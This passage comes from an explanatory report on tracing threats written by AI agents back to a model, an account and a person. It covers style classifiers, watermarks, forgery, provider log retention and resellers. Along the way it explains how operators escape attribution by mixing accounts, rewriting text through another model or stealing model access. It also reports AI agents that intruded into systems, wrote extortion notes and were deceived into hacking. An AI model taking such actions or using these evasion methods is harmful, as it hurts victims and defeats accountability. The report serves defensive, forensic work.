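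The classifier relied mainly on timing, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much the pauses varied. It performed worse when random delays were added between actions, but retraining it on delayed sessions largely fixed this. A change of harness was a much bigger obstacle. In a comparison of six models, a classifier trained on sessions from one harness scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on sessions from another, about the same as guessing. After training on both harnesses, it scored between 0.74 and 0.81. It also transferred poorly between websites, with scores below 0.30. A site owner would therefore need recordings of each model in each common harness on that site. The visit must also be long enough, since the average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after a hundred.

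### Short, disguised and rewritten texts

The main difficulty with Keller's email may be the lack of comparable samples rather than its short length. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to answer in at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. But that classifier had learned from thousands of similar answers to similar prompts, and nobody has thousands of blackmail emails from each candidate model. The investigator could try to generate some, if the models don't refuse. Without suitable samples, the result is much less certain. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports that existing methods often lose a good deal of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text and on later versions of the same models.

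The operator's instructions can change the style further. In the AgentTrace experiment, Zhao and colleagues also tried a conventional classifier based on vocabulary and short word sequences. It recognised 94% of the genuine GPT-4o runs but only 12% to 24% of the runs by each impostor, for an overall accuracy of 29.6%. A deceptive system prompt was the only disguise. This classifier was simpler than the one Sun and colleagues used, so the result doesn't prove that every text classifier would fail. An OpenClaw operator who edits SOUL.md to make an agent blunt or chatty may also change its style without meaning to hide anything.

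A classifier can often identify the original model even after a second model has rewritten the text, if the classifier was trained on text rewritten in the same way. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers of the five chat models, and a classifier trained on such paraphrases identified the original model 91.4% of the time. The figure was 91.8% for translations into Chinese and 58.1% for summaries, again with a classifier trained on the same kind of text. An investigator usually doesn't know whether anyone rewrote an email, let alone with which model, and these figures don't show how accurate a classifier trained on ordinary output would be on rewritten text.

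Models can also write alike because developers trained one on the output of another. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Style appears to follow the training text more than the underlying model. *Who's Behind the Text?* uses this to identify a model's "teacher", the model whose output it was trained on. Its method, ATLAS, identified the teacher correctly for every such model in its tests. If Keller has an email that looks like ChatGPT's work, it may therefore have come from a model trained on ChatGPT's output and running on the sender's own computer, in which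 case OpenAI has no record of it.

### When the true source is not on the list

All the accuracy figures for these classifiers so far, except the one for models later added to LLMmap, come from tests in which the true model was among those the classifier had learned. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will pick a model on it even when the true one is missing. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok and then gave it Grok's texts, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

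Texts from an unlisted model can make a classifier's attributions much less reliable. In an invented example, a classifier covers models A and B and identifies each correctly 95% of the time. It receives 1,000 texts: 400 from A, 400 from B and 200 from an unlisted model, C. Because C writes rather like A, the classifier wrongly assigns 160 of C's texts to A.

| True source | Assigned to A | Assigned to B |
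|---|---|---|
| A (400 texts) | 380 | 20 |
| B (400 texts) | 20 | 380 |
| C, unlisted (200 texts) | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 560 | 440 |

A wrote 380 (68%) of the 560 texts assigned to it. An investigator who relied on the advertised 95% would be wrong about nearly a third of the texts assigned to A. The error rate also depends on how common unlisted models are. If C had written 600 of the texts and A and B 200 each, only 28% of the texts assigned to A would be A's. In a real case, nobody knows what share of texts comes from unlisted models, and anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model adds another.

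The usual remedy is to have the classifier leave a text unassigned when its confidence is below a threshold. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a test of attribution for long texts, sets this threshold in advance and counts leaving a text unassigned as correct when the text comes from a model new to the classifier. Suppose that in the example with 200 texts by C, the threshold blocks 80% of C's texts and 20% of both the correct and the incorrect assignments of texts by A and B. The classifier then assigns 352 texts to A, of which 304 (86%) are A's, but it leaves 160 texts by A and B unassigned.

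Existing methods vary in how well they detect a model that isn't on their list of known models. Pasquini and colleagues report an accuracy of just over 82% for LLMmap on this task. Browser behaviour is less dependable. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed each model from the list in turn and measured how well the classifier separated its sessions from those of known models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 on one task. Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to recognise when it was on the list, scored below 0.5 on three of the four tasks, which means the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more likely to come from a known model than sessions that actually did.

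The Hugging Face intrusion would have been a hard case for all these methods because no outsider could have had samples from the unreleased research model that most of the attacking agents used. A classifier might have assigned the commands to one of OpenAI's public models, identifying the right company but the wrong model. It might equally have picked another company's model, and Hugging Face would then have pursued the wrong company.

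### What a match proves

A good match is evidence that a particular model, or a close relative of it, produced the text or the actions. The evidence is stronger when investigators have already narrowed the list of candidates by other means. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier scored about 0.97 on two tasks with two candidate models, compared with 0.78 and 0.74 on the same tasks with all 14. If police seize Brandt's computer and find a harness set up for only two models, they can run both under his instructions and compare the results with the threatening email. A mismatch could also be useful, for instance if Brandt insists that his agent only ever used Claude and the email looks nothing like Claude's output under those instructions.

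Matching a text to a model does not identify the account that used it, however accurate the classifier is. Settings that differ between customers, such as the sampling method, leave little trace in the text. Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart texts that one model had produced with different sampling methods, and were right at most 60% of the time when choosing between two. A customer's instructions leave clearer traces, but another customer can copy those instructions.

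A match may also cover only part of an operation. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone attacker who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. An investigator who correctly traced one of the attacker's scripts to GPT-4.1 would have had reason to contact OpenAI, but would not have known which account to ask about or that Anthropic should be contacted too.

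## Can a watermark lead from a text to an account?

A model's fingerprint is much the same for all its customers, but the provider controls the watermark and could, in principle, give every account its own. A watermark in the email to Maria Keller would then identify the account used to generate it, and nobody would have to identify the model first. Normally, only someone with the provider's secret key can test for a watermark. Anthropic and OpenAI both watermark text and state that their watermarks do not identify users.

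### How the watermark gets into the text

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the green-list method. A model produces text one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. To add the watermark, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into green and red lists, then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token before the draw. The split changes from token to token and looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.

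With δ = 2, a green word becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a red one. Suppose "pay" and "settle" are equally likely and only "settle" is green. The watermark raises the probability of "settle" from 50% to 88%. But if "pay" started at 99.9% because nothing else fits, it would stay above 99%. The watermark therefore affects the text mainly where several words fit.

A detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It reproduces the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

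z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer without the key would use about γT green tokens, and z measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations. If γ is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens has 140 green ones, then z = 40/√50, or about 5.7. An unrelated text would score this high about eight times in a billion.

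Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, for a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. With δ = 2, they detected 98.4% of about 500 passages of 200 tokens. Most of the misses were passages in which few next tokens were likely, often because the model was reproducing text from its training data. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name, unless the detector counts the pair only once.

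### One key or 100 million

An investigator would need about five tests to find out whether any of five providers generated Keller's email, and a false match at 140 green tokens would be extremely unlikely. But suppose one provider gave each of 100 million accounts its own key. The provider would have to test the email against every key, and with an eight-in-a-billion chance of a false match per key, about 0.8 unrelated accounts would match on average. The investigator should therefore expect nearly two matches, the right account and about one wrong one, and might not be able to tell them apart by score alone.

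Texts from outside the provider would be a bigger problem. If a person wrote a 200-token text, at least one of the 100 million keys would more likely than not produce 140 green tokens. A provider that accepted this score as proof would accuse a customer over most of the human-written texts it received.

A stricter threshold solves this, provided the text contains enough signal:

| Green tokens out of 200 | z | Chance for one unrelated key | Expected false matches among 100 million keys |
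|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.0 | 3 to 4 in 100,000 | More than 3,000 |
| 140 | 5.7 | 8 in a billion | 0.8 |
| 145 | 6.4 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 |
| 160 | 8.5 | Negligible | Practically none |

The average passage in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment had 159.5 green tokens, so a strong watermark in an unedited text of this length could single out one account in 100 million. But the margin is small. Replacing 33 scattered tokens would reduce the average to about 140, because each replacement also changes the lists for the token after it. Length matters as much, because if Keller's email had only 100 tokens and 70% were still green, z would be 4 and around 3,000 unrelated accounts would match.

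A false match is much less likely when other evidence has already produced a shortlist of accounts. With 50 candidates, the chance of a false match at 140 green tokens out of 200 is about 4 in 10 million.

### The watermarks in use

The best-known deployed method is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Nature, 2024). Google uses it in Gemini, and Claude's watermark is a version of it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

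SynthID-Text draws several candidates for the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a value, then runs a knockout tournament in which the higher value advances. In a simplified tournament with two draws, suppose again that "pay" and "settle" are equally likely and that "settle" has the higher value. Both draws produce "settle" a quarter of the time. Half the time they produce one of each and "settle" wins, so its probability in this position is 75%. In other positions "pay" has the higher value, so over a long text neither word becomes more common. The detector recalculates the values for the words in the text and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

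Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects the quality of text, using nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some of them watermarked. It compared how often users gave each kind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and found no statistically significant difference. The test showed that a provider can watermark text at that scale without making users less satisfied. It did not measure how often a detector would recognise watermarked text found outside Gemini, such as in an email.

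Independent tests have found weaker detection. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. The companies may use stronger settings. But checking a passage against 100 million account keys at a 1% false-positive rate would produce a million false matches, so a detector good enough to screen essays for AI text could be useless for identifying an account.

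OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, in October 2026. In some earlier watermarks, the key determines every choice, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. textGrain leaves part of the choice random, within an adjustable limit. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this randomness makes the watermark harder to detect.

Anthropic says that nobody can trace its watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI says that its watermark contains no personal data and can't identify a user, according to Infostart's *Egy korszak lezárul* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Nemecek and colleagues don't dispute such claims but argue that outsiders can't verify them. A provider that secretly gave each customer a different key could identify the customer behind a text by checking which key matched, and no outside test could tell this apart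 from the use of a single shared key.

Even the presence of a watermark is hard to confirm from outside. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect one in Claude Fable 5.1's output by having the model reproduce a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four fruits. If the output is watermarked, a particular number should shift the choice towards the same fruit however the sentence begins. None of the first ten versions of the test found such a shift, although Anthropic states that the model is watermarked. An experiment on an open model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the sequence before it has already occurred, and if the software also counts sequences in the prompt, text copied from the prompt goes unmarked.

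In a redesigned test, the probability of the favoured fruit varied by 57 percentage points between numbers on Fable, but by only 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the test's preset rules. One of the other two models showed a similar shift after Anthropic began marking it, which supports the watermark explanation. But an unwatermarked open model had also varied by 59 points on this test.

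### Writing an account number into the text

A provider can mark 100 million accounts separately with one key, rather than a key for each, by using a multi-bit watermark, which encodes a number in the choice of words. Numbering that many accounts takes 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. *SAEMark* (2025) summarises one such scheme, by Qu and colleagues (2024). The scheme divides the user's number into segments, pseudo-randomly assigns each token to a segment and uses that segment's value to determine the green list. A detector can then recover the number segment by segment.

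This makes the search easier but doesn't add evidence. Dividing 200 tokens among 27 bits gives each bit about seven tokens, and for some of those the model will have had no real alternative. To get around this, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2026) encode every bit at every token and direct more of the signal towards bits that are still weak. They tested numbers of up to 64 bits.

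Reported performance is improving quickly. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) achieved an 89.8% match rate for 32-bit messages in 200 tokens, against 20.8% for an earlier scheme called BiMark. *HiMark* (2026) achieved an extraction accuracy of 90.01% for 32 bits in 300 tokens after paraphrasing. Such figures need careful reading, because high accuracy per bit can still mean low accuracy for the whole number. If a detector reads each bit correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 27 bits right only about 6% of the time.

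A misread number can also point to the wrong customer. With 100 million accounts, about three-quarters of all 27-bit numbers are in use, so a single wrong bit will usually produce another customer's number. Longer numbers reduce this risk. If the provider spreads the same accounts at random over 32 bits, only about 2% of the numbers are in use, and most errors will match no account. Gloaguen and colleagues' other proposal, to report a confidence score for each bit, would help too. An investigator who could rely on 20 of the 27 bits would be left with at most 128 accounts, a useful shortlist to compare with payment records or login times.

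An operator with several accounts can weaken the evidence by mixing their output. If he builds a 200-token message by mixing sentences in equal parts from two accounts, each with its own key and a watermark as strong as Kirchenbauer and colleagues', a test with either key would find about 130 green tokens and a z of 4.2. The keys of about 1,300 unrelated accounts would also reach that score by chance. If each account wrote one continuous half, the provider could test the halves separately and expect only 0.13 false matches for each. With multi-bit account numbers, the detector gets contradictory signals wherever the two numbers differ, and may return a third customer's number. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) suggests that a simplified version of its design for services with many users might work with green lists, but does not test this experimentally.

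*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes another multi-bit scheme, warns against using a detected number as the only evidence in a serious case. That seems right even for an accurate scheme, since the number would identify only an account, not whoever was using it.

### Marking what an agent does

Agents that break into systems produce mostly commands and tool calls, which leave little room for a watermark. A call to an email tool has to contain the tool's exact name, the right fields and the recipient's address, and a synonym in any of these would break the call. Code leaves more room, for example in comments and variable names, but Nemecek and colleagues' detector did little better than chance on code. Anthropic says that code generally contains less of the watermark than other text, because the watermarking software doesn't change a token if a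 different choice would cause an error.

Some researchers therefore mark the agent's decisions instead of its words. *Agent Guide* (2025) uses a key to select certain actions and makes the agent slightly more likely to choose them. In *AgentMark*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) encode an identifier in the agent's choices between tools and subgoals without changing how likely each choice is overall. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentWM, which varies the sequence of tool calls an agent uses when several would do the same job.

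Each decision can carry only a little information. A choice between two equally good tools carries at most one bit, and if the agent would pick one of them 90% of the time, the choice carries at most 0.47 bits. At that rate, a 27-bit account number needs at least 58 decisions, even before allowing for errors, and Keller saw only one action, the arrival of an email. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses eight bits, enough for 256 identifiers. If 100 million accounts were divided evenly among them, each identifier would match about 390,000 accounts.

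These watermarks are also fragile. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, report that in AgentMark's own robustness test, paraphrasing the agent's observations cut bit recovery to 16.8%. The test held the key fixed, but in AgentMark's design the key for each step depends on the context, so the test didn't capture the further loss that a changed key would cause. Renaming a tool also breaks decoding in all three earlier schemes they examined. Their alternative groups actions by meaning so that a paraphrase does less damage, but each step carries about half as much information.

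The larger obstacle for an investigator is that, in the session-bound design, the agent's owner places the watermark. To check it, the verifier needs a record of what the agent observed at each step, which actions were available and how likely each one was. This design could help an honest company show that an agent was its own. But Brandt would have no reason to mark an agent he was using for threats, and a victim rarely sees enough of the agent's choices to run the test.

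### What survives editing

The providers' watermarks generally survive light changes but not a thorough rewrite. In OpenAI's own tests, as Infostart reports them, the detector recognised about 80% of 200-token texts and 95% of 400-token texts under good conditions. In a separate test with 400-token texts, it recognised about 92% before editing, 66% after synonyms had replaced a tenth of the words and 17% after changes to a quarter of them. Infostart's report gives no false-positive rate, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Nemecek and colleagues.

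The steep fall makes sense if each word choice depends on several preceding words. In the SynthID-Text setup that Desyatirikov tested, the detector needs each token and the four before it. If an editor changes a tenth of the tokens at random, all five are intact at about 59% of positions. If the editor changes a quarter, the share drops to 24%. textGrain may differ in detail, but any watermark that depends on nearby words will have this weakness.

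Paraphrasing and translation do more damage because they replace most of the words. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier studies in which both greatly reduced detection of this type of watermark. OpenAI is still examining how translation affects textGrain. Multi-bit watermarks may also be getting better at surviving edits. After an editor replaced a tenth of the tokens in 200-token texts, Park and colleagues' method correctly recovered 86.0% of 16-bit messages, compared with 30.7% for BiMark. However, 16 bits can distinguish only about 65,000 accounts.

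Translation by a watermarked model also adds a watermark. If a person writes a threat in German and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word and the result is marked as Claude's. An operator could also generate a threat with one provider's model and have another provider's model rewrite it. Any surviving watermark would then lead to the second provider, which might have seen only a request to improve a letter.

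Failing to find a watermark reveals very little about where a text came from. The text may be too short or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected, or it may come from a model that doesn't add one.

### How a watermark could frame someone

Forgery is the opposite problem, where a text's watermark points to the wrong source. The simplest kind requires no technical skill. Someone who wants to embarrass Anthropic can write a vile message and ask Claude to translate it under some harmless pretext. The watermark would be genuine, but a newspaper would be wrong to treat it as proof that Claude wrote the message. Anthropic warns that a detected mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. The same can happen without malice. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could add an AI watermark to its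 own press release just by having Claude tidy it up.

Account-specific watermarks would expose individual customers to this risk. Suppose Brandt is innocent and runs an agent that answers his business mail. A stranger writes to it as a customer, asks for help wording a firm demand for payment and pastes the reply into the threat to Keller. The threat now carries Brandt's number, and his provider has a record of the agent generating those words. Only evidence of how the request reached the agent could clear him, and the watermark can't provide it.

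A more capable forger might learn to imitate a watermark without using the provider's service for the forged text. For a fixed key, the same preceding words always favour the same candidates, so a large collection of marked text contains information about the key. A leaked key would be worse, since anyone with it could choose the favoured words directly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider both a public detector and a private one behind an online service. A public detector lets victims run the test themselves, but it makes forgery easier if publishing it means publishing the key.

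Ji and colleagues measured this risk for marks in agents' behaviour. When the groups of actions were public, a forger who adapted to the system succeeded every time. When the researchers assigned the groups with a secret key, the success rate fell to the detector's normal false-positive rate at their main setting. No comparable figure exists for commercial watermarks that carry account numbers, because no provider says it uses one.

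### Who has to mark text, and who does

The main legal reason for watermarking text is Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. It requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that tracks the rules.

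A Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet the duty. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page says that joining is voluntary; around 190 organisations had signed by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code treats providers' logs of generated text as useful but not sufficient on their own, and recommends adding metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data. The duty does not require a mark that identifies the customer, and the advice on metadata discourages including such information.

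EU law would not require Brandt to label the email either. The separate duty to disclose AI-generated text generally applies only to published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week of August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. As passed, it requires marking for images, video and audio but not text. It would therefore not apply to Keller's email, though it might apply to a threat that contained a generated photograph.

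Watermarking varies by provider and by how the customer uses the model. Google has watermarked text in its Gemini consumer products since 2024. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, including text generated through its API, Claude Code and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A 3 December 2026 copy of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including older ones such as Opus 3. But for six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. An API customer can change them with one line of code, perhaps without thinking about watermarks.

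OpenAI's rollout leaves a wider gap for agents. In October it said it would add the textGrain watermark to ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in the EU over the following weeks. In November, TIMEWELL could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users. API customers worldwide can switch it on for certain models, but it is off by default. OpenClaw and similar harnesses normally reach OpenAI's models through the API, so an agent's threats would carry the watermark only if its operator had switched it on. With open-weight models, the operator runs the sampling software and can leave the watermark out, unless the developer has built one into the weights.

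Keller can't test the email herself. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* reports that OpenAI initially gives access to its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, but law enforcement agencies can apply to use it. If the police used it and found a watermark in Keller's email, they would know to ask Anthropic rather than another company. They would still need Anthropic's records to find the account.

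## What do model providers record, and who can obtain it?

A provider's stored prompts and answers can show which account produced the email to Maria Keller. Its account data, such as a name, a payment card and network addresses, can link that account to a person. Providers generally keep account data for as long as someone remains a customer, but they delete many prompts and answers within weeks, and for some customers they never store them. The police may then be unable to tell which account produced the email, even though the provider still has the account holder's name.

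### How long the text survives

OpenAI logs all use of its API by default to look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the results of automatic safety checks. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Google keeps its Gemini API logs for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

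Anthropic's practice is less clear. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it committed in June 2026 to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. By December, its *API and data retention* described conversation content as "not retained by default", except for its most capable models. Both can be true, since 30 days is an upper limit, but an investigator can't tell from them whether the record of a week-old call to an older Claude model still exists.

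Under zero data retention, a model provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grant it only to customers they approve. Google's version removes the most. According to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, it clears network addresses and account IDs as well as the text before writing a log entry. Companies that host open-weight models often make zero data retention the default. Together AI applies it to every new customer organisation, according to its *Zero data retention*. Fireworks also stores no prompts for open models by default, but Fireworks' *Zero data retention* describes one exception, an interface that keeps conversations for up to 30 days unless the customer turns storage off.

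| Company (API customers, 2026) | Prompts and answers by default | Longer storage | With zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Some hosted conversations and agents until the customer deletes them | No text, with a few exceptions; account and billing data remain |
| Anthropic | Deleted within 30 days; kept at least 30 days for the most capable models | Flagged text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | Flagged text and safety results may remain |
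| Google (Gemini API) | 55 days | Files until they expire or the customer deletes them | A log entry with no text, network address or account ID |
| Together AI | None for new organisations | Stored text if the customer turns storage on | Token counts, model names, times, account and billing data |

Suppose Keller received the email on 3 March, the same day the agent wrote it. The ordinary log entry may be gone by 2 April if the operator used OpenAI's API, but it should remain until 27 April if he used Google's. If he used Together AI, the company might never have stored the text.

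Anthropic keeps text for up to two years if its automatic systems flag it as violating the company's rules, and keeps the associated safety scores for up to seven years. For customers with zero retention, it may still keep flagged text, and it keeps the results of its safety checks whether or not the text is flagged. After two years, an investigator might still find a score showing that an account did something suspicious in March, but not the text itself. The systems might not flag Keller's email, because a demand for 900 euros with a threat in the last paragraph looks much like ordinary debt collection.

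How long records are kept also depends on the type of product. A provider that runs the agent on its own servers has to store the agent's progress. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of its hosted Managed Agents until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI's interface for hosted agents follows the same rule. Such records may outlast the ordinary logs by years, but a suspect can delete them. For companies that use Anthropic's compliance tools, Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines for six years by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps private customers' chats and coding sessions for up to five years if the customers allow it to train models on them.

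The same model can leave different records depending on where the operator bought access. A customer who uses Gemini through Google Cloud instead of the Gemini API comes under Google Cloud's rules. For Gemini models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI", which covers most of them, Google Cloud may log prompts for up to 90 days, but only after a safety classifier flags them, and it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement by default. For the latest Claude and GPT models that it resells, it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days unless the model's maker has approved an exemption. Amazon likewise handles the data when a customer uses Claude through its Bedrock service. Anthropic may therefore be the wrong company to ask for records, even when an investigator has correctly identified Claude as the model.

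### When the customer holds the log

In June 2026 Anthropic began to require storage of requests to its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days on every platform that offers them, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker might use one account to request a list of a company's servers and another to request a program that tests passwords. Neither request looks serious alone, and a safety check that discards each one immediately can't connect them.

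Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers objected to leaving their data with Anthropic. The company's compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets the customer store the logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches the logs for patterns of misuse and sends warnings to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share more.

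These arrangements work well when an employee or a thief misuses an honest company's account, because the company has the evidence and a reason to examine it. They work badly when the customer is the suspect. If Brandt owns the firm that deployed the agent, he also controls the log and receives the warning.

OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse, and then store and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it has committed to notifying the customer in writing first, which would alert a guilty customer. The change also can't recover text that OpenAI never stored.

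### From the account to a person

The identity information in an account can range from a verified passport to a throwaway email address. OpenAI only "occasionally" asks users for further information such as a government ID, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. It may also require a check before it gives access to certain models or products. For this check, a person provides a physical identity document and possibly a selfie, while a business provides its legal name, address and registration number, according to *API Organization Verification*. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to collect many verified accounts. But customers who fail the check keep the access they already have, and an operator content with older models may never need to be verified.

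Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits checks to "a few use cases". An outside company, Persona, holds the identity documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system and discloses them in response to a valid legal demand. A verified identity shows who completed the check, but not necessarily who was using the account when the harmful act occurred.

Without an identity document, investigators have to work from payment records and network addresses. A card number leads to a bank, which normally knows who its customer is. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists the network address of the device or browser as part of its log data. If that address belongs to a home connection, the internet company may be able to name the subscriber. But agents often run on rented servers, and investigators then have to ask the hosting company who paid for the server.

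Account linkage uses the same data to connect accounts to each other. Suppose the webmail account that sent Keller's email and an account at a model provider both show logins from the same network address within the same minute. The match is strong evidence of a link if five people share that connection at home, but weak evidence if a mobile network has put 2,000 customers behind the address. In either case, a payment card that appears on both accounts would be much stronger evidence.

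### Resellers, routing services and stolen access

The provider's account is often in someone else's name than the operator's, because many customers reach models through another company that has its own contract with the provider. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, passes large batches of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic without keeping the inputs or outputs, and leaves storage to them. But it keeps content that violates its policies as evidence for law enforcement, for up to a year.

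OpenRouter offers access to models from many providers through one account. It does not store prompts or responses unless the customer opts in, except where the law requires it or a model has special safety rules. It records data about each request, including the number of tokens, and users can't delete these activity logs. If OpenRouter calls a provider with OpenRouter's own key, the provider may have the text of a threat but know only OpenRouter as its customer. OpenRouter would know which customer sent the request, but by default it would not have the text.

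Investigators might still be able to match the two records. Suppose the provider logged the threat as the output of a request with 1,842 input tokens and 96 output tokens, at 09:14:07. OpenRouter may have handled hundreds of requests in that second, but probably only one with those token counts. The match would fail if the companies count tokens differently or their clocks disagree by more than a little. The provider must also have stored the text. A customer can tell OpenRouter to use only providers that don't store it, and then neither company has a copy of the threat.

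Theft causes a worse problem, because tracing the account then leads to a victim. In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported on an agent built to run on other people's models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent searched the internet for unprotected AI services, including models that companies ran on their own machines, and used them to plan its attacks. This practice, called LLMjacking, saves the attackers money, and a provider that notices the abuse will ban someone else's account.

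Symantec caught the agent with a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, counting all visitors and not just this agent. Symantec captured the agent's full set of instructions in the summer. They described about 74 tools and allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. The decoy didn't run any of the tools, so the capture shows what the agent was designed to do but not how many victims it had.

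It also shows a weakness in the attackers' method. An agent has to send its instructions to whatever model it uses, so the owner of a hijacked model can read them if the machine keeps a log. That owner may know much more about the attack than the people it harms, and will have at least the last network address the requests came from. But the owner has to notice the intrusion first, and few people who leave a model unprotected are likely to check its log.

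### Investigations that began with the provider

A provider that detects misuse itself starts with the account and then has to identify the victims and the person responsible. Anthropic described such a case in its threat intelligence report of August 2025. A criminal it called GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then to extort them, in some cases for more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to take and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with partners, but it did not publicly name the person.

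In November 2025, Anthropic attributed a spying operation to a group it called GTG-1002, which it assessed "with high confidence" was sponsored by the Chinese state. The Blaze reports that Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and found that the operators were using groups of Claude Code agents against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators had persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that the agents carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

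The public report gave the level of confidence but not the evidence behind it. Several security researchers complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other companies could use to look for the same attackers in their own records. The complaint is fair, because outsiders couldn't check whether the evidence pointed to a government, to a criminal group in China or to someone who had rented servers there. What the operators said about themselves was no help, since they had lied about who they were from the start. Anthropic may well have had good evidence in its account data, and publishing it could have helped the attackers avoid detection next time.

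Sharing the evidence with a few independent investigators would be a partial remedy. Anthropic planned this for three other incidents, disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which its own models had broken into real computer systems. The Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic was both provider and operator, so there was no customer to identify. It said that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, as OpenAI had after the Hugging Face intrusion.

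Even a provider that operates the agent and holds every record may take a long time to notice what the agent has done. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the incident in August and told the Australian government in September. If OpenAI had told the government immediately, the government might have secured its own records between a day and two months earlier, depending on the exact dates.

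The delay would have mattered even more if an ordinary customer had been responsible. It lasted at least 32 days, counting from the last day of June to the first of August, so OpenAI's standard API log could already have expired unless the company had a reason to keep it. Google's 55-day retention period might have been long enough, depending on the exact dates.

### What the authorities can demand

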